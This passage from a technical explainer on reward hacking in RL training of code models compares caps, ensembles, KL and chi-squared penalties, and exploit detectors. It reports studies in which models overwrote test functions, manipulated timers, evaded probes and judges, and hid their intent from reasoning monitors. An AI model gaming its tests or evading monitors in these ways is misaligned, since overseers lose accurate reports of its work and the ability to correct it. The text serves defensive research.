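A cap needs no multiplier. It replaces a score $S$ with $\min(S, c)$, so raising the score above $c$ adds no reward. If PPOCoder capped each match score at 0.6, the near-copy that fails a test would get −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9, and the correct program that takes a different approach would still get 1.4. Even a correct program with no matches would get 1. Unlike a smaller weight, a cap leaves the match scores at full strength below $c$.

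A cap limits the reward one program can get from a score, but a policy can still collect that reward on every program it writes. The speed scores in Li and colleagues' code experiments were already capped. With the 60-millisecond limit, a program that finished in 1 millisecond scored no higher on speed than one that took 59 milliseconds. The policies still learned to write fast programs that did not solve the problems.

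*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a gradual alternative for learned reward models:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{ref}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the output's reward and $r_{ref}$ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. If $r - r_{ref}$ is the log-odds that the output is good, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. Adding $u$ for several scores gives the logarithm of the probability that the output is good on all of them, assuming the scores are independent.

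Under this transformation, raising a poor score earns more than raising a good one. An increase from −2 to −1 adds 0.81, while an increase from 2 to 3 adds only 0.08. In this invented example, the readability and security scores are measured relative to the reference:

| Program | Readability | Security | Plain sum | Each score capped at 1 | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.63 |
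| Elegant but insecure | 5 | −2 | 3 | −1 | −2.13 |
| Secure and more readable | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.36 |

The plain sum ranks the insecure program above the one that does well on both security and readability. The cap and the log-sigmoid reverse this order, but the cap gives the two secure programs the same score, while the log-sigmoid still gives a small reward for better readability.

The transformation makes no difference for yes-or-no scores. Li and colleagues used $\log \sigma(4(R - 0.5))$ for each score, which turns a 1 into −0.13 and a 0 into −2.13. The total is therefore twice the plain sum plus a constant, and GRPO normalises it to the same advantages. The runs on mathematics collapsed like those with the plain sum. Using a different slope for each score would amount to choosing weights. Li and colleagues did not test the log-sigmoid on code, where it might suit graded scores such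 as a judge's marks better than test results.

### Asking several reward models

A policy can also exploit errors in a learned score before reaching any cap. One defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that an error in one of them counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for this approach. The combined score can be the average, or the lowest score if the developer wants to be more cautious. Suppose three judges grade programs for readability out of ten:

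| Program | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear code | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Code that exploits a quirk of judge 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Poor code with flattering comments | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 8 |

Judge 1 alone would give the code that exploits its quirk a higher score, while both combined scores rate the clear code higher. But neither combined score helps against flattering comments if those comments mislead all three judges. Averaging $n$ models divides the variance of their independent errors by $n$ but doesn't reduce the errors they share.

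Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising a policy against one reward model did not improve its score under another model trained on the same data, so much of the apparent gain came from errors specific to one model. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more diverse ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes.

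Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared network, small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters, and averaging the parameters of several models. It cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

This research concerns models of human preferences, not rewards for code. An ensemble could help with a style judge or a learned vulnerability detector. It helps little with compilers and tests, because running the same tests again repeats any mistakes in them.

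### What a KL penalty leaves unchanged

A KL penalty doesn't depend on knowing which score is unreliable, because it charges for every departure from the starting model. PPOCoder's ablation supports using one to keep training on code stable. But the penalty doesn't correct a reward that ranks programs in the wrong order. The policy $\pi^*$ that maximises reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ is

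$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

A 0.2-point lead in reward multiplies a program's odds against another by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. PPOCoder's near-copy has this lead over the correct program, with 1.6 points to 1.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Shojaee and colleagues used for program synthesis, the factor is about 55. If near-copies started out 100 times rarer than correct programs, they would end up about half as common.

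With a larger reward, the best policy can cheat often even if the starting model almost never does. A cheat that turns a failed test into a pass gains 1.3 points, which multiplies its odds by $e^{26}$, or about 200 billion. If the starting model cheats once in a billion programs and fails the rest of the time, the best policy under this penalty cheats 99.5% of the time. In practice, the policy might never sample such a rare cheat, but then the protection comes from the cheat's rarity, not the penalty.

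Li and colleagues tried two strengths of KL penalty with the plain sum, on mathematics only. These are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt:

| Training | 1.7B: brevity | 1.7B: negative answers | 4B: brevity | 4B: negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Correctness only | 31.0 | 31.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Plain sum, no KL penalty | 11.9 | 2.1 | 20.7 | 3.4 |
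| Plain sum, $\beta = 0.01$ | 13.5 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain sum, $\beta = 1$ | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and the model learned almost nothing under the strong one. An intermediate value might have worked better, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

### Rare programs with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which a KL penalty gives almost no protection. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

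$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, then for any average proxy reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy and the true reward has a light tail, such policies may do no better than the starting model on the true reward.

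A reward for speed shows how this could happen with code. Suppose a program's reward is its measured speed-up over a reference, and one in a million of the starting model's programs interferes with the timer so that it records a 1,000-fold speed-up. A policy that does this 1% of the time adds about 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. If another trick occurs once in a trillion programs and records a millionfold speed-up, using it once in 100,000 programs also adds 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The KL penalty for the same gain is smaller when the exploit is rarer and more extreme.

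PPOCoder's reward can't have this problem, because it always lies between −1 and 3, excluding the KL term. Capping the speed-up at 10 would similarly limit the gain from the 1% timer exploit to 0.1, down from about 10. The cap must apply to each program's reward, since Kwa and colleagues show that capping only the average doesn't solve the problem.

With light tails, a KL limit also limits how much the proxy reward can rise. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. Independence clearly fails for programs that cheat on their tests, where the error is large because the program is wrong.

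The paper's measurements suggest that catastrophic cases are uncommon with current kinds of reward model. Rewards from two open models that score text, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were broadly consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low divergence exist, and training may not find them. None of the experiments involved code.

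### Choosing a different distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. For example, a developer might reward self-driving cars for average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. Optimisation can break this correlation by moving the policy towards behaviour that was rare when the developer chose the proxy.

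Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable distance penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce. For a model that writes one program per prompt, it can compare complete programs:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

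The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$r g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)}$$

If the proxy reward rises by half a standard deviation, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees some improvement as long as $\chi^2$ is below 0.69. With a correlation of 0.3, $\chi^2$ must be below 0.27.

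Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, but not on code. In all four settings, penalising distance between the situations that policies reach gave a higher true reward than the usual practice of penalising distance between their individual actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version.

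For code, the choice of distance changes which behaviour is expensive. This table compares three changes, assuming that the policy shifts probability between two groups of programs without changing the mix inside either group:

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Timer exploit: from one in a million programs to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Programs that exit at once: from 64% to 100% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
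| Correct solutions to a hard problem: from 0.1% to 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

A chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage the timer exploit, while a KL penalty would barely affect it. But both distances are small for a policy that settles on programs that exit immediately, because Qwen3-1.7B already wrote such programs 64% of the time in Li and colleagues' experiments. Both distances are largest for a policy that learns to solve the hard problem, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the immediate exits would also prevent the policy from learning to solve it.

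## Penalties for detected exploits

A penalty for detected exploits targets only the behaviour that the developer wants to stop, unlike a distance penalty. A detector checks each rollout for exploits, and its output becomes one more component of the reward. The detector can be a simple rule, such as a check for changes to the test files, or a model that reads the code. Either way, it is another proxy, and it misses some exploits and wrongly flags some legitimate programs.

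### When cheating still pays

Suppose passing the tests adds $C$ to the reward, an exploit always makes the tests pass, and a flag costs $P$. The detector misses a share $m$ of the exploits and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest attempts, which succeed with probability $\rho$. An exploit then earns $C - (1-m)P$ on average and an honest attempt earns $\rho C - fP$. Honest attempts earn more when

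$$P > \frac{(1-\rho)\,C}{1 - m - f}$$

as long as $m + f$ is below 1. Otherwise no penalty is large enough.

The table uses the rewards from *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking on code. A correct program earns 3, a correctly formatted answer earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. The last column gives the value the penalty must exceed when every honest attempt fails.

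| Detector | Exploit | Failed honest attempt | Honest attempts, 20% correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 10% misses, 10% false alarms | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.75 |
| 30% misses, 30% false alarms | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 7.5 |

With a perfect detector, an exploit earns the same reward as a failing program. With a 90% accurate detector, an exploit earns as much reward on average as an honest attempt on problems that the policy solves 20% of the time, and more on harder problems.

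False alarms matter as much as misses in this formula because they reduce the reward for honest attempts. But a very cautious detector requires a large penalty. If it never raises a false alarm but misses 90% of exploits, and honest attempts always fail, the penalty must be more than ten times the reward for a correct program.

Larger penalties make each false alarm more harmful. Suppose a GRPO group has two correct programs and two failures, and the detector wrongly flags one correct program. With a penalty of 3, the flagged program gets the same advantage as the failures, −0.58. With a penalty of 3.75, it gets −0.91 and the failures get −0.39, so the update discourages the correct program more strongly than the failures.

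The developer can instead discard flagged rollouts, which is called screening. A false alarm then only wastes a rollout. But caught exploits aren't penalized and missed ones still earn the full reward, so exploits can only push the policy towards cheating. Suppose 200 of the 256 rollouts in a batch are exploits and a fifth of the honest ones are correct. A detector with 90% accuracy leaves about 20 exploits and 10 correct programs, so exploits make up two thirds of the successes the policy learns from.

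### A coding task with a deliberate loophole

*Steering RL Training* tested both remedies on medium and hard LeetCode problems, 992 for training and 113 for evaluation. The trained model was Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode turned off. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace it. If the model defined its own `run_tests()` in its answer, that definition overwrote the real one.

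The researchers counted a rollout as reward hacking if it passed its own version of the tests and failed the full set. They trained each version of the policy three times, for 200 steps of GRPO.

The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a remedy, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models hacked in about 79% of their answers on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still tried to replace the test function. The evaluation used ten different function names, so the models had learned to do more than write the name `run_tests`. Some of their replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the results without checking them, and others contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's mistakes.

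This is better evidence of unaided discovery than the runs by Hu and colleagues, in which the models had already received information about the exploits. But the prompt still named the function. When the researchers added that `run_tests()` uses assertions and raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%. That was a single run, but some of the 79% may have occurred because the model didn't understand what the function was for.

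They then compared penalties and screening, using several detectors:

- A perfect detector knew the results of the full tests. The researchers also flipped some of its verdicts at random to simulate accuracies of 90% and 70%.
- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the starting model's internal activations. It flagged about 5% of honest answers when the researchers set its threshold.
- A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the prompt and the answer and returned 1 or 0. Its instructions told it not to trust comments in the code.

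The table shows how often the resulting models hacked, or how many of the three runs "hacked", meaning that exploits outnumbered correct programs at some training step:

| Detector | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Full tests, some verdicts flipped | 90% | 15% on average, one run hacked | Less effective than the penalty |
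| Probe | 80% with the penalty | 0%, no runs hacked | One run hacked |
| Judge | About 50% | Some protection, but worse coding | Two runs hacked |

Penalties were therefore better at preventing hacking, but screening did less damage to coding ability. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). With both methods, a less accurate detector led to a less capable model.

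Models trained with the perfect detector solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, whether the researchers used penalties or screening. The researchers suggest that even the models without a loophole may have tried something similar to hacking, or that hacking is associated with poor reasoning. But a perfect detector with a penalty of 3 gives almost the same reward as the full tests, so there is little reason to expect a real advantage. Variation between runs could also explain the difference. The significance test averaged each problem's results over the three runs before comparing them, so it gives little indication of how much a fourth run might have differed.

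Screening with the perfect detector discarded every exploit but didn't quite eliminate hacking. Answers that solved the problem and also replaced the test function counted as correct, so training continued to reinforce replacing it.

In one run with the 90% detector, a few exploits went undetected at around step 50. By about step 100, they made up 20% of the rollouts and earned 0.8 on average, as in the first table, while an unflagged failure earned 0.5. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the exploits' average to −0.10. Honest failures would then have averaged 0.1 if the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them.

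The arithmetic doesn't predict every run. Only one penalty run ended with more than 20% hacking, and it was apparently this one. By the same arithmetic, the 70% detector made cheating even more rewarding, yet none of its penalty runs seems to have ended with that much hacking. A policy has to sample an exploit and escape detection several times before the average matters, so luck early in training probably has a large effect. Most runs either avoided hacking entirely or ended at 40% to 60%, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a remedy works.

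The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. During training, a system prompt tells the model to exploit the loophole or to care only about passing the tests. The developer removes this prompt afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to cheat only when asked. The protection was modest and varied widely between runs. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

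### How well models recognise exploits

Haiku's poor accuracy partly reflects a limited budget, since the researchers used a small model without reasoning and asked it only once per answer. But stronger models also find this difficult. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested six recent models on TRACE, a set of 517 recorded coding sessions. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 types of exploit, in ten categories:

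| Target | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Changing tests, targeting known cases, gaming coverage | Replacing a check with one that is always true |
| Quality of the solution | Degenerate code, gaming complexity, manipulating style | Adding more lines of comments than of code |
| Sources of information | Information leakage, tool abuse | Using a debugger to read the expected values |
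| Running environment | Runtime manipulation, exploiting timing and resources | Filling a cache with the expected results |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them, accepting about 81%. The sessions average 26 messages, so an exploit may span several steps.

GPT-5.2 had the best detection rate, 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. Deshpande and colleagues describe the higher figure as the share of exploits detected, but they define the rate as a macro F1 score, which averages how well the model identifies exploits and how well it identifies honest sessions. Random guessing would score about 50% on this mix of sessions if the score has its usual definition. A useful but cautious detector could still score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when it saw one session at a time, but it missed most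 of the exploits. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed exploits, so a developer can't use it to set the size of a penalty.

Shortcuts are easier to notice when a judge can compare them with sessions that do the work properly. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points when given ten sessions together. For all models, most of the benefit came from going from one session to five. With GRPO, a developer could give the judge the whole group of answers to a prompt. These might be easier to compare than the groups in TRACE, which appear to mix different tasks.

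With this method, all six models were better at naming the type of exploit when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when only 25% were. Detection is therefore likely to get worse when the developer most needs it, as an exploit spreads through the policy's rollouts during training and leaves fewer honest answers to compare it with.

The models were also much better at recognising changed tests than information leaks or manipulated style, whose detection requires some understanding of what the user wanted. They often excused an exploit because the user had accepted the result or the coding agent had disclosed the shortcut. Deshpande and colleagues tested models available in January 2026, so newer ones may do better. Exploits that a policy discovers during training may also differ from synthetic ones.

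### Training against the detector

A fixed detector can become less accurate as the policy changes. In *Steering RL Training*, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during runs in which the policy hacked, and hardly fell in the others. In one screening run with the judge, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge was less than 50% accurate on the longest answers, so it discarded nearly everything, and almost all the rollouts that remained were exploits. In a run where the policy got past the probe, the later answers contained more comments, including false descriptions of the code. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from very few runs.

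The follow-up paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) makes the case more firmly. Policies learned to evade even highly accurate probes and judges by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Detectors that gave policies more information through the reward suppressed hacking better, but policies also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems could reduce hacking. This fits the formula above, because a higher success rate makes honest attempts more rewarding. The improved detectors also worked on medical conversations and biographies. An earlier version reported that hacking there fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the November version claims only that some interventions returned it to its level before training.

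Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found that reading a model's reasoning caught far more hacking than watching its actions alone, but that optimising against such a monitor taught models to hide their intent. This is a reason to base the reward on the code and use the reasoning only for audits.

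OpenAI proposed this separation in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for penalizing attempts to exploit the test environment and for keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The separation is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company measures how well monitors can read its models during training and again before deployment.

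### Why an exploit matters beyond its task

The main argument against tolerating an exploit that affects only a few training problems comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They reported that learning to hack in production training could lead a model to behave badly in situations unrelated to the hack, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to the account of their results in *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on a perfect detector reduced this effect, as did inoculation prompting.

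*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models and tools, and also found misalignment. It covered two of Anthropic's settings, which introduce the exploits either through the prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents. The most serious examples came from the prompted setting, but some document-trained models misbehaved more often overall. In some runs, the model learned to hack while describing an honest attempt in its written reasoning. Misalignment was more common when the model openly discussed the hack in its reasoning.

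Two other experiments found much less egregious misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments with loopholes. Both models learned to hack but did not become egregiously misaligned. Khursheed and colleagues trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments. Its egregious misalignment also stayed near zero, although it took harmful actions slightly more often in one evaluation of simulated workplace tasks.

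One possible explanation is that the prompts and documents in the earlier experiments taught the models something about what kind of system cheats, and reinforcement learning alone did not. This is a guess, because the models and training environments also differed. Learning to hack can lead to broader misalignment, but it doesn't always.

The evidence that hacking itself spreads to other coding tasks is stronger. The models Yudelson and Ivanov trained also hacked in new environments built differently from the training ones, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The hacking rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38% on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or adding special cases. Khalifa and colleagues saw hacking spread similarly from their arithmetic task to ordinary Python functions.

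Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model good principles beforehand would prevent this. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model still learned to hack on coding tasks. On one benchmark of software bugs, all three monitoring models caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did of the original model's hacks. It seemed to hack on tasks where hacking was harder to spot.

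### Warning signs that need no detector

The simplest check is to plot the average of each component separately, before applying weights or normalisation. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, the separate curves show accuracy falling while the combined reward rises. This pattern is a good reason to stop a run and read some outputs.

Plotting each auxiliary score separately for passing and failing programs also helps. If running time improves mostly among the failing programs, the policy is probably learning to exit early. Masud and colleagues recommend a related test after training, in which the developer removes each reward component in turn and measures the effect on the real task instead of on the combined reward.

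Component curves can't reveal an exploit of the tests themselves. In the loophole experiment, the correctness curve would have looked excellent because the harness reported a pass for nearly every program. Detecting this kind of exploit requires isolated hidden tests that never contribute to the reward. If the harness reports that 90% of programs pass but only 15% of all programs pass the hidden tests, at least 75% passed the harness and failed the hidden tests. Some of those programs may have ordinary bugs rather than exploits, but the reward reinforces wrong programs either way.

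A detector's flag rate can also mislead. A fall from 20% to 2% could mean that the policy has stopped cheating or that it has learned to evade the detector. Reading a random sample of unflagged programs that passed can help distinguish the two. If 2% of such programs are exploits that a careful reader would recognise, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one.
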